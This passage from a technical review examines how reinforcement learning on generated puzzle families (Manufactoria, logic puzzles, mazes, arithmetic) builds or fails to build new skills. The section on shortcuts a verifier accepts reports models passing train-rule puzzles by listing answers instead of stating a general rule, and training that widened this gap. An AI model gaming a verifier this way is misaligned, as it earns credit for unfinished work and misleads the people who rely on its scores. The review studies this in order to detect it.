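With c = 1/10,000 and w = 10,000, this is about 50%. Such a change is sharpening by definition, but anyone using the model would call it a new ability. Wu and colleagues prove that this idealised kind of reweighting cannot lower pass@k, so the losses on counting legs must have another cause. Learning to answer some questions may have worsened the model's answers to others.

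In practice, researchers disagree about how rare a success can be before training no longer finds it. Sun and colleagues designed DELTA partly to study this.

### Why a pass/fail reward can teach nothing

Sun and colleagues train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method mentioned earlier that compares attempts at the same problem. If an attempt earns reward r, and the rewards in its group have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the attempt's score is

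A = (r − μ) / σ

With one success in 16 attempts, the mean reward μ is 0.0625 and the standard deviation σ is about 0.242. The successful attempt scores about 3.87 and each failure about −0.26, so training makes the successful program much more likely and the others slightly less likely. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and every score is zero, even if one program was one character away from working.

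Partial credit can break the tie between wrong programs. If the reward is the share of test cases passed, a program that passes six out of ten scores higher than one that passes four.

### Manufactoria's robots

In Manufactoria, each robot carries a tape of colours, and the solver designs a factory that accepts the right robots or changes their tapes. The factory's two types of working node are pullers and painters. A puller removes the colour at the front of the tape and sends the robot to a node that depends on that colour, while a painter adds a colour to the back. The factory accepts a robot that reaches the end node and rejects one that has nowhere to go or loops forever.

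For example, suppose all tapes are blue and red, and the factory must accept those that contain a blue immediately followed by a red. Two pullers are enough:

| Puller | Front is blue | Front is red | Tape is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Go to second | Stay at first | Reject |
| Second | Stay at second | Accept | Reject |

A robot with the tape red, blue, blue, red starts at the first puller and stays there after losing its first red. It moves to the second puller after losing the first blue and stays there after losing the next. After losing the final red, it reaches the end. Whenever the robot is at the second puller, the last colour removed was blue.

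Sun and colleagues invented the notation and the puzzles, and they give two other reasons for treating them as new to any model. Solutions to the original game survive only as images on old websites. Sun and colleagues also argue that working with only two node types requires different strategies from ordinary programming.

This last reason is weaker for HAS, the family in their main experiment. A HAS puzzle asks for a factory that accepts tapes containing a given run of colours, such as red, yellow, yellow. The two pullers above form a finite-state machine, the textbook device for finding such runs, and the untrained model could already propose using one. In a failed attempt that Sun and colleagues print, where the run was blue, red, red, red, its output proposed simulating a finite-state machine and listed states for how much of the run had been seen.

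The attempt failed because the model left out the keyword that makes a node a puller. It also rejected robots at the first wrong colour, so even with the keyword, its factory would have accepted only tapes that begin with the run. After training, the model planned much the same solution to the puzzle, but it included the keyword and sent robots back to the correct earlier state after a mismatch.

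These two attempts suggest that training mainly taught the model to build a familiar machine correctly in an unfamiliar notation, which is a smaller step than inventing the method. We can't tell from them why thousands of other attempts failed. Asking the untrained model to write the same machines in a familiar programming language would show how much of the difficulty came from the notation.

### From no successes to nearly 100%

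The HAS family has 742 training problems and 100 test problems. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a pass@128 of 0%. Sun and colleagues tried three ways of rewarding it:

- With a pass/fail reward from the start, training got nowhere.
- With partial credit throughout, the reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, while fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test.
- With partial credit first and a pass/fail reward afterwards, the full-pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps. It then rose suddenly, and the trained model solved essentially all the test problems.

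Training with partial credit alone may have levelled off because partial credit also rewards factories that detect nothing. For example, a factory that rejects every robot passes every test where rejection is correct. Pass/fail scoring removes that reward, but it only helps if some attempts already pass every test.

The plateau lasted 450 steps. At 768 attempts per step, that is about 346,000 attempts, or some 470 for each training problem. Sun and colleagues shortened the plateau by saving successful solutions and showing them to the model again when the same problem came up, although the model then took longer to reach its final level. Adding feedback about failed tests also made the jump come earlier, but it made training less stable.

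They saw similar jumps when training Nemotron-14B, a larger model from another developer, on HAS, and when training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on another Manufactoria family and on the bouncing-ball problems. The published settings list a single random seed, so the length of the plateau could differ considerably between runs. The other Manufactoria run also collapsed when training continued past its peak. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a follow-up to ProRL, reports similar instability: its model's scores on programming problems fell sharply as training continued. The remedy was to reset the optimiser and the reference model used to limit how far training can move the policy.

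#### Is this grokking?

Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise "grokking", a term that Power and colleagues introduced in 2022 for something different. In the original cases, a small network first memorises its training examples, and much later its accuracy on new examples suddenly rises. In DELTA, the model fails the training problems themselves until the jump, and the curves that Sun and colleagues use to show grokking across models plot success on training data. The delay is in finding any working solutions, not in moving from memorised answers to a general rule. The final score on the test problems shows that the model generalised, but not that it memorised first.

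### What do zero successes show?

If n independent attempts at a problem all fail, the highest success rate compatible with this at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no successes, the limit on the success rate is about 2.3% after 128 attempts and about 0.04% after 8,192. If all 12,800 attempts across 100 problems fail, the limit on the family's average success rate is about 0.023%. This holds even if some problems are easier than others, because unequal rates with the same average make an unbroken series of failures less likely.

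An average success rate of one in 10,000 is quite possible, since it would produce no successes in 12,800 attempts about 28% of the time. At that rate, training with 768 attempts per step would still produce one success about every 13 steps. Each success would give GRPO something to reinforce, so it is puzzling that plain pass/fail training stalled.

A simple model of training suggests one answer. Suppose every success raises the model's success rate on the whole family by the same small fraction g. When the rate p is higher, successes are more frequent and each one also adds more, so p grows in proportion to its own square. If it starts at p₀, then after t steps it is

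p = p₀ / (1 − t/T), where T = 1/(768 × g × p₀)

With p₀ = 1/10,000 and g = 3%, T is about 434 steps. The success rate is only 0.1% at step 390, reaches 1% around step 430, and then rises quickly. (Nobody has measured g; 3% is chosen to resemble the plateau in the HAS experiment.) If p₀ is 1/100,000 instead, the same rise takes about 4,300 steps. Sun and colleagues report that 1,000 steps take about three days on 16 high-end processors, so a run of ordinary length would seem to make no progress.

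On this account, the partial-credit phase works by raising the starting rate enough for the jump to happen within the run. The simple model also produces a long plateau and a sudden rise without any moment of discovery. The curve alone therefore can't show whether the language model discovers the key strategy at the jump, as Sun and colleagues describe, or improves through steady feedback.

The stall has other possible explanations. A success on one puzzle may teach the model little about the others, and each training problem comes up only about once every 15 steps. The first programs to pass the tests may also have passed by luck, without a sound method. To help decide between these explanations, researchers could run the untrained model a million times on the training problems, count the successes and read the programs. This would take about as many attempts as 1,300 training steps.

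### When partial credit and easier problems help

The staged reward doesn't work for every family. In PREPEND puzzles, the factory must put given colours at the front of the tape, but painters can only add to the back. When Sun and colleagues trained a model on this family with partial credit, the score rose modestly and then levelled off, while the full-pass rate stayed at zero.

It is easy to see why PREPEND is harder. To put blue and red in front of a tape of blues and reds, a factory can paint yellow, blue and red at the back as a first step. It then moves colours one by one from the front to the back until the yellow marker arrives, and removes the marker. For the tape RB, this gives

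RB → RBYBR → BYBRR → YBRRB → BRRB

A factory that does only part of this leaves the wrong tape for nearly every input, so it gets little partial credit, whereas a partly correct HAS factory can sort many tapes correctly.

Sun and colleagues also tried to teach the model HAS by training it on easier families first, instead of giving partial credit. After training on 350 basic puzzles, the model practised on either 560 REGEX puzzles or 535 COMPR puzzles, then moved on to HAS. A REGEX puzzle might accept tapes that repeat red, blue, red one or more times, with an optional blue at the end. A COMPR puzzle treats blue as 1 and red as 0, and might accept binary numbers of at least 13. The two families were about equally hard for the reference models used to set DELTA's tiers, but practice on REGEX led to near-complete success on HAS, while COMPR left the model stuck at a low pass rate.

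They attribute the difference to structure, since REGEX and HAS both involve finding patterns. This is plausible, but the comparison has only one family of each kind. Repeating it with several pattern families and several number families would show whether structural similarity explains the difference.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, got a different result for partial rewards. On a graph-search task that the base model never answered correctly, denser rewards, incentives for diverse attempts and finer assignment of credit all failed. Adding easier problems to the training set eventually let the model solve the hard ones, with no change to the training algorithm. Both results make sense if partial credit helps only when pursuing it leads towards a complete solution, as it apparently did for HAS but not for PREPEND or the graph searches.

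#### Why the gaps between levels matter

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, offer a theory of why easier problems help. Their simplified network must apply a chain of transformations in the right order. It can already carry out each transformation and only has to learn which comes next. They prove that rewarding the final answer can teach the network short chains, but that beyond a critical length the initial learning signal becomes exponentially small.

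When the training data mixes chains of different lengths, the network learns the shortest first, which makes slightly longer ones learnable. Progress is steady if each length is only a modest multiple of the one before, but with larger gaps, training goes through long plateaus followed by sudden jumps. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers with different mixtures of digit lengths, and they cite DELTA's jumps as an example of it.

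The proofs concern a one-layer network with part of it frozen, so they don't establish what happened in Manufactoria. But they suggest checking the order in which the model learned to solve HAS puzzles, which require finding runs of different lengths, from three colours to at least five. If it learned to find three-colour runs well before longer ones, the easier puzzles in the family probably helped it learn the harder ones.

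The idea of moving a model from easier to harder generated problems predates this dispute. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) generated 5,600 inequalities for Lean, 100 for each combination of seven composition depths and eight levels of expression complexity. They supplied no proofs for these problems, only for 100 separate easy ones. Their 774-million-parameter model alternated between searching for proofs and training on those it found, a method called expert iteration.

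At the greatest depth, the model proved only six of the 800 inequalities, while the same search without retraining proved none. In expert iteration, the model learns only from successful proofs, so it couldn't have made any progress by training on the deepest level alone and had to learn first from problems it could already prove.

#### Generating problems at the edge of ability

A fixed set of problems becomes less useful as a model improves, because the model solves a growing share of them on every attempt. In *Frontier Learning*, Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026) keep generating problems during training and adjust the generator's settings to the model's current ability. In Countdown, for example, one setting might use four numbers up to 10, and another six numbers up to 100.

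They rate each problem by what they call regret. This is zero if every attempt fails, and otherwise one minus the share of attempts that succeed. With 16 attempts and a success rate p, the average regret is

1 − (1 − p)^16 − p

Regret is highest when p is about 17%. The program picks settings with high regret more often, changes them slightly to find new ones, and also tries some settings at random. Across five kinds of task and three model families, this worked better than training on a fixed set. On a dice task, it reached 71.8 in a long run, compared with 33.3 for the fixed set.

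Regret gives almost no guidance where the model hardly ever succeeds. At a success rate of one in 10,000, average regret is only 0.0015. The method starts from settings the model can sometimes solve and moves gradually to harder ones, so it needs a generator whose difficulty levels are close enough together. For a family like PREPEND, someone would first have to devise easier versions that lead up to it.

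### Can training build a new procedure from familiar steps?

DELTA can't show exactly what Qwen had learned before training. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by training a small network from scratch on material they generated themselves. The network learned rules for replacing letters with strings and strings with letters. One rule, for example, reduces "ae" to "c" and another reduces "bc" to "a", so "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The training material contained only single steps like these, never the shortcut from "bae" to "a".

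The network then practised reducing long strings to a single target letter, with a pass/fail reward. A program checked the final letter and the format, but not whether the steps were valid. On the harder problems, writing out every ordinary step would exceed the 256-token limit, so the network had to find a shorter way.

Before reinforcement learning, the network solved none of the 16 problems at each of the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. Afterwards, it solved them reliably within 16 attempts. It first got better at ordinary steps, and valid shortcuts became common only after thousands of training steps. Plain pass/fail training could work here because 60% of the training problems had ordinary solutions that fitted within the limit, which gave the network some early successes to learn from.

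Abdulsalam and colleagues also fine-tuned the network on its own successful attempts. The network improved faster at first but soon levelled off, and most of its shortcuts were invalid. This method trains the network to copy everything in a successful attempt, including bad steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO also uses failed attempts, so it discourages steps that are more common in them than in successful ones.

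Shortcuts also depended on the earlier training. They emerged reliably only if the network had seen several reductions in a row, and largely failed to develop when it had seen about as many in total but fewer in a row.

A similar experiment with Qwen3-4B used logic circuits. After learning to remove one gate at a time, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that were short enough for this method to fit within the limit. It rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasingly difficult levels, with 16 attempts at each circuit, and every success used at least one valid shortcut. The model also learned to simplify "X or (Y xor Y)" to X, which works because "Y xor Y" is always false. Training had never required this shortcut, but the model applied it correctly on seven of the nine circuits that tested this.

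These experiments are the best evidence against the view that RLVR only selects complete solutions the model already produces. They don't show that RLVR can teach missing basic steps, because the models already knew the steps and the problems were hard because the ordinary solution was too long. Nor do they rule out very rare successes before training. The 16,384 failures at each of the hardest levels in the string task are compatible with an average success rate of up to about one in 5,500. But by the end of training, most of the multi-step shortcuts the network used were ones it had found at earlier stages, so it wasn't relying on a new lucky guess for each problem.

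## What can a generated family not show about learnability?

A high score on new instances of a generated family shows that a model can solve the problems that generator usually produces. Researchers often want to conclude more than this, and each further claim needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model solves this generator's problems | Success on new instances from the same generator |
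| The model has learned the intended procedure | Success on problems from an independent generator, including cases where likely shortcuts give wrong answers |
| The skill is learnable in general | A proof about a defined class of problems and a defined training method |
| The model will use the skill on ordinary problems | Gains on problems from outside the generator, compared with suitable baselines |

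If a model makes no mistakes on 300 new instances drawn at random from a generator, its error rate on that generator's output is below 1% with 95% confidence. This holds only for the same generator at the same settings. Another program might produce the same questions in different proportions, and the model's error rate on those could be much higher.

### Two samplers for the same logic puzzles

The proportions matter because they can create shortcuts, which are ways of getting right answers on a generator's usual output without the intended skill. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* with BERT, a language model from 2018 that is tiny by current standards. They trained it on logic puzzles in which it had to decide whether a statement about Alice followed from some facts and rules. For example, suppose Alice is kind, and the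 rules are "if kind, then brave" and "if brave and tall, then calm". It doesn't follow that Alice is calm, because nothing establishes that she is tall.

The puzzles use up to 30 adjectives and 120 rules, and take at most six steps of reasoning. BERT is large enough to solve them all. Zhang and colleagues proved this by setting its parameters by hand so that each layer carried out one step of reasoning. They wanted to know whether training would produce such a solution.

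They wrote two programs to produce the puzzles. The rule-first program picks facts and rules at random, then works out which statements follow. The label-first program decides at random which statements will be true, then picks facts and rules that fit. Either program can produce any puzzle in the family, but some kinds of puzzle are much more common in one program's output than in the other's. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on each program's puzzles and tested both models on both kinds. These are the percentages of right answers:

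| Trained on | Tested on | No steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Each model appears to have learned to reason when it is tested on puzzles from the program that generated its training puzzles, but its accuracy can fall to little better than chance on puzzles from the other program.

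One shortcut was to guess the answer from the number of rules. Adding a rule can make a new statement follow but can never stop an old one from following. In the example, adding "if kind, then tall" makes Alice calm. The answer is therefore "yes" more often in puzzles with more rules. In the rule-first puzzles, it was "yes" for about 50% of those with 38 rules and 93% of those with 80.

Zhang and colleagues then balanced the training puzzles so that, for any number of rules up to 80, half the answers were "yes". After training on these, the model got 68.1% of the six-step label-first puzzles right, up from 57.3%. The number of rules evidently accounted for some of the model's errors, but not all of them.

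Balancing several features at once soon becomes impractical. For one combination of two features, the answer was "yes" 97.5% of the time, so to get equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, the program has to generate 20 times as many puzzles as it keeps. Adding a third feature raises this to about 56 times. Some of these patterns come from logic itself, so a more careful programmer would have run into them too.

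### What a second generator can catch

The practical remedy is to test the model on problems from an independent generator that chooses them in a different way. Unlike balancing, this can catch shortcuts that nobody has thought of. The new problems should otherwise be about as hard as the original ones, because larger numbers or longer texts could lower the score on their own.

The additional generator's puzzles must also stay out of the training data. When Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on a mixture of both programs' puzzles, it did almost perfectly on both. They then changed the label-first program slightly, so that true statements had more alternative proofs, and accuracy on six-step puzzles dropped to 55.2%.

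Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, ran a similar test with mazes. They trained a network of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a written-out search and a correct path. The mazes came from Wilson's algorithm, which produces every loop-free maze with equal probability. The network then got further training by reinforcement learning, also on Wilson mazes. These are the percentages of test mazes it solved:

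| Test mazes | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson's algorithm | 79.9 | 89.6 |
| Kruskal's algorithm (loop-free, many short dead ends) | 83.2 | 91.7 |
| Depth-first algorithm (loop-free, long corridors) | 54.0 | 62.4 |
| Caves carved by a random walk | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Randomly placed walls | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The network solved the mazes made by Kruskal's algorithm but failed on the caves, so an experimenter who tried only one kind would have reached a different conclusion about whether it had learned a general method. The Kruskal mazes are the closer parallel to the logic puzzles, because they have no loops and Wilson's algorithm could have produced any of them. The caves can contain loops and open chambers, which the network had never seen. Its failure on them shows that its method didn't extend to a new kind of maze, although the search algorithm it was trained to imitate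 would have solved both kinds.

Reading a model's written steps is not a reliable substitute for such tests. Valmeekam and colleagues used a program to check whether each written search was a valid run of the algorithm. In a network trained on mazes with randomly placed walls, reinforcement learning raised the share of correct paths from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Another network was trained on Wilson mazes paired with searches from unrelated mazes. None of the searches it produced were valid, yet it solved 83.3% of new Wilson mazes, slightly more than the network trained with the correct searches.

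Some systems can solve problems from a generator they weren't trained on. The network in *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) was tested on 1,000 mazes made by an algorithm that wasn't used in training. It found a valid path in all of them and the shortest path in 99.4%. It is not a language model, and the test grids were the same size as the training grids. *SLR* (2025) reports that training language models on logic problems from one generator also improved their accuracy on CLUTRR, a separate generated benchmark about family relationships.

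### Shortcuts that the verifier accepts

A verifier that checks too little can also reward a shortcut. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in generated puzzles about trains. The model is told what several trains look like and which ones go east, and must write a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual verifier applies the rule only to the trains in the question, so a model can pass by listing answers, such as "train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east", without giving a general rule.

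Helff and colleagues checked each answer again after renaming the trains and cars. A general rule still works after this change, but a list of names doesn't. These are the results on the 250 hardest puzzles, with the last column worked out from the other two:

| Model | Solved with a general rule | Passed only with the original names | Score from the usual verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 puzzle | about 50% |
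| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 puzzles | about 68% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 puzzles | about 77% |

The usual verifier would have ranked the weakest of the three models first. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Helff and colleagues describe the shortcut as specific to reasoning models trained with RLVR. None of the models without this training used the shortcut, but two of the three Olmo models trained with RLVR didn't use it either, so RLVR doesn't always lead to it. Their training experiment is better evidence about the cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the verifier. With the usual verifier, the model's reward kept rising after about step 250, while the reward it would have earned under the renaming check levelled off. By step 500, the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming check as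 the verifier, there was almost no gap.

A generator can remove some shortcuts in advance. The one in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses random strings as predicates, changes the names in every problem and shuffles the order of the axioms and the answer options. To make a statement unprovable, it corrupts a randomly chosen axiom from the proof, so that the axiom's position doesn't reveal the answer. These precautions sensibly guard against cues in the wording and order, but a pattern like the number of rules in Zhang and colleagues' puzzles would remain after renaming and shuffling.

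### What does a failure show?

A failure shows that one model didn't learn the skill from one set of training problems, with a particular reward, budget and training recipe. Changing any of these may change the result. In the Manufactoria experiments described earlier, the same model went from no progress to almost complete success after the reward changed. A model can also fail a test even if it has learned the right method. The model that inverted string functions, for example, went back to guessing on longer outputs.

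The choice of easy or hard training problems can decide which method a network learns. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to identify which points on a map were connected by links, directly or through other points. A two-layer network trained on random maps of 20 points was almost perfect on new random maps, but it almost never got the whole map right when the map consisted of two separate chains of ten points each.

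Ye and colleagues prove that a simplified Transformer with L layers can solve this task perfectly if no two connected points are more than 3^L links apart. Each layer triples the distance the model can cover, so two layers can cover nine links. The ends of a ten-point chain are nine links apart, so a two-layer network of this kind can solve the task on the chains.

Their explanation is that too many of the training maps had longer paths. On these maps, the network couldn't work out every connection and did better by guessing that two points were connected if both had many links, so training made this guess its general method. When Ye and colleagues removed these maps from training, both the simplified networks and standard Transformers learned the exact algorithm.

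The network failed at first partly because some of its training problems were too hard for it. An experimenter who saw only that failure might have concluded that Transformers can't learn connectivity, or might have tried to fix it by adding even harder maps.

### Learnability in learning theory

In learning theory, "learnable" describes a whole class of rules. Under the standard definition, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984, a class is learnable if one method can use examples to find a good approximation to any rule in it. For any distribution of examples, the method must have a probability of at least 1 − δ of finding a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples from the same distribution. The number of examples and the running time may grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, 1/ε and 1/δ.

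This definition is much broader than the everyday claim because it covers every rule in the class, every distribution and every problem size. But it is also weaker in that it requires success only on the distribution that supplied the training examples. BERT's near-perfect scores on puzzles from the program that generated its training data would therefore count as successes, even though it used shortcuts.

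Parity is the classic example of a rule that is simple to state but hard for some training methods to find. Each input is a string of 0s and 1s, and the answer is whether the number of 1s in certain hidden positions is odd or even. If the hidden positions are the first and third, the answer is "odd" for 100 and "even" for 101.

A program can treat every example as an equation and solve for the hidden positions. With 100 positions and no errors in the data, it needs only slightly more than 100 random examples. Neural networks instead learn through many small adjustments, each of which should reduce the error a little. This works badly when the strings are random and there are many hidden positions, because every wrong set of positions gives the right answer exactly half the time, even if it is nearly correct. Guessing the first three positions in the example above, for instance, gives the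 right answer only when the second digit is 0. Nothing therefore indicates which of the roughly 10^30 possible sets are closer to the correct one.

Parity can become much easier to learn if the examples show intermediate steps or if most of the digits are 0. It therefore makes little sense to call a rule learnable or unlearnable without naming the training method and the kind of examples.

#### Varying learnability while keeping the scored answers fixed

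*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) describes an experiment that varies how learnable a pattern is without changing the set of answers used for scoring. The models had 418 million to about 3 billion parameters and were trained from scratch on arithmetic texts in which half the solutions were wrong. In the main version, the wrong answer to a multiplication is the right answer plus one of ten fixed offsets, selected by the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem. For 17 × 6, for instance, the 7 might select an offset of 4, which turns 102 into 106.

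Other versions select the offset by adding two or three last digits and keeping the last digit of the sum, which is harder to learn. Another version picks wrong answers at random, and another uses the remainder after dividing the sum of all the numbers in the problem.

To score a model, Krestnikov lists every wrong answer that the random version could have produced, about 17 per problem, and calculates

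share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all the listed wrong answers)

A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training text gets a share of about 50%. These are the results for models with 474 million parameters:

| How the training text selects the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| One digit | 43.4% |
| Sum of two digits | 49.2% |
| Sum of three digits | 48.8% |
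| Sum of all the numbers | 54.8% |
| At random | 54.9% |
| No wrong answers in training | 97.2% |

The version that adds all the numbers follows a rule that is easy to program, but models of every size failed to learn it. It had almost the same effect as random errors. In this experiment, the effect of the errors depended more on whether the models could learn to predict them than on whether the errors followed a rule.

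Krestnikov acknowledges some weaknesses in the comparison. A share below 50% may mean that the model has shifted towards the wrong answers or that it is less sure of its arithmetic, and the measurements don't show which. The random and one-digit texts also contain different problems, and the version that adds all the numbers doesn't use the list of ten offsets. Even in the one-digit version, the correct answer was more likely than the wrong answer the rule selects, with 65.1% of their combined probability.

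Keeping the scored answers fixed avoids a mistake that led Krestnikov to withdraw a claim from the first version of the paper, that models filter out less predictable errors. Krestnikov had compared the correct answer with a single wrong one and found that models preferred the correct answer in 47.0% of cases when the texts used one false rule, and in 79.1% when they used two. The increase can occur without any preference for the correct answer, because a model that divides its probability equally between right and wrong answers gives the correct one 50% and each of two wrong ones 25%. When the correct answer was compared with all the wrong answers together, its share hardly changed, from 47.9% with one false rule to 47.8% with two.

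#### Why experiments can't settle the general claim

An experiment covers a finite number of problem sizes and training methods. Networks that learn a task with 20, 50 and 100 digits may still fail with 1,000, and if they fail with 100, an untried method might succeed. A proof can cover every size, but only for a precisely defined network or training method, which is why Ye and colleagues had to simplify the Transformer. Experiments can still make a general claim more plausible, especially if different teams get the same result with different generators and models.

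### How new is a new family?

A problem can be new in its numbers, wording and notation but still call for a method the model already knows, as Manufactoria's HAS puzzles seem to do. It is easier to test whether a model remembers particular problems than whether it knows a method. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a popular set of 500 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly without seeing the end of the question. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen reproduced none and answered only 2% correctly. This is strong evidence that it had seen much of MATH-500 in training.

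The finding helped explain why several studies had reported that reinforcement learning improved Qwen's scores on such problems even when the rewards were random or wrong. Wu and colleagues got the same result on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but found little or no benefit with Llama. Either Qwen was so good at mathematics that almost any training helped, or the training was bringing out answers it had memorised.

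To decide between these explanations, Wu and colleagues wrote RandomCalculation, a generator of arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps. The expressions were randomly generated after Qwen's release, so the model can't have memorised the answers. They trained it on 700 expressions with five steps, and separately on 700 with ten. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly made the model worse. They concluded that contamination explained the earlier gains from random rewards.

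This is a good use of a generated family, but it doesn't rule out every other explanation. Long arithmetic expressions are very different from competition problems. Random rewards might strengthen a habit, such as writing solutions in the style of a computer program, that helps with competition problems but is of little use for plain arithmetic. New competition-style problems would make a closer comparison. Wu and colleagues also found that the model scored much better on MATH-500 without the standard chat format, so part of the gain in training came from getting used to that format.

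The reward also differs from the usual pass/fail one. Because the answers have many decimal places, exact matches are rare, so Wu and colleagues give partial credit. For an answer a and a correct value b, the reward is

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. One of their examples is

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81²

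The correct value is about 8,586.0004. A model that skips the middle part and adds 45² to 81² gets 8,586, which receives a reward of 0.9998. A rough estimate of 8,000 receives about 0.47. Higher rewards on this family therefore don't always mean the model carries out more of the steps correctly. The comparison between correct and random rewards still holds, since random rewards didn't reliably help even by this lenient measure.

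### Do the gains carry over to ordinary problems?

Training on generated problems can improve scores on questions from outside the generator, at least for small models. The clearest evidence comes from *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (Kabra, Yin and colleagues, ICLR 2026). The researchers trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on generated arithmetic word problems and on questions about invented people, such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" They also used two families from Reasoning Gym, the generator library mentioned earlier. In one, the solver works out how two people in a family tree are related, and in the other, who is lying and who is telling the truth.

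The test questions came from five benchmarks, most of them based on Wikipedia. The prompt included the passages needed to answer them, so the models had to find and combine facts from the text rather than remember them. Training on any of the four generated families improved scores on all five benchmarks. After training on the questions about invented people, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had relative gains of 56% to 131%, but its original scores were low, including 36 out of 100 on one benchmark and 14 on another.

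Part of such a gain may come from learning to put the answer in the right format. Kabra and colleagues tested this by training models with a reward for the format alone. They also compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on worked solutions to the arithmetic problems. These are the scores on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require facts from two Wikipedia passages. The score measures how far the words of the answer overlap with those of the correct one:

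| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 59 |
| Format reward only | 38 | 64 |
| Supervised, generated arithmetic | 40 | 58 |
| Reinforcement learning, generated arithmetic | 48 | 67 |

Kabra and colleagues conclude that the Qwen3 models' gains came entirely from learning to combine facts. This is convincing for the smaller model, which gained 12 points, compared with only 2 when trained with the format reward alone. The larger model gained 7 points, but the format reward alone produced a gain of 5. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so it is unclear how much of the larger model's gain reflects better reasoning. Format training alone raised the score of an older model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, from 2 to 43.

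A model's score on the generator's own problems can be a poor predictor of its performance on other problems. Supervised training raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on the generated arithmetic from 2% to 77%, compared with 65% for reinforcement learning, but helped much less on HotpotQA. Training on real questions of the same kind as the test questions still worked better than training on generated ones, so generated data are most useful where real questions are scarce or expensive.

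Work in mathematics provides similar evidence. Yeo and colleagues, who change word problems by editing their equations, report an average improvement of 8% on several benchmarks with only 100 seed problems, compared with 4% from training on the seeds alone. They also describe RLVE, a 2025 project with 400 hand-built generators that adjust their difficulty to the model, and report that adding generators improved reasoning.

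#### The same procedure in another form

Transfer can fail even when the procedure stays the same. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* using planning problems, in which some steps can happen at the same time and the solver must find the shortest total time. If water takes 10 minutes to boil, and meanwhile the cook chops vegetables for 5 minutes and then fries them for 8, the meal takes 13 minutes. The researchers wrote each problem in ordinary language, as a graph with a time for each step, and as a piece of code with its input. All three versions require finding the longest path through the steps.

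Across four training methods and several families of small models, training on graphs or code usually led to high scores on new problems in the same form, but did not reliably help with the problems in ordinary language. Scores on the ordinary-language problems sometimes rose significantly, but even then they remained well below those on the trained form.

Symbolic practice was more useful as preparation for practice in ordinary language. Lin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning for 80 steps in three different ways, then tested it on 225 planning problems in ordinary language:

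| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Graphs for 40 steps, then ordinary language for 40 | 78.2% |
| Ordinary language for 80 steps | 69.8% |
| Ordinary language for 40 steps, then graphs for 40 | 43.1% |

Starting with graphs gave the small model the same score as GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024 that had no special training for the task. The reverse order may have done so badly because the model lost some of its skill with ordinary language while training on graphs. An experimenter who tried only the reverse order would have concluded that graph training was harmful.

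The benefit was less consistent in other subjects. Starting with code raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 38.5% to 43.5%, but made no real difference in physics, where the scores were 55.5% without it and 55.0% with it.
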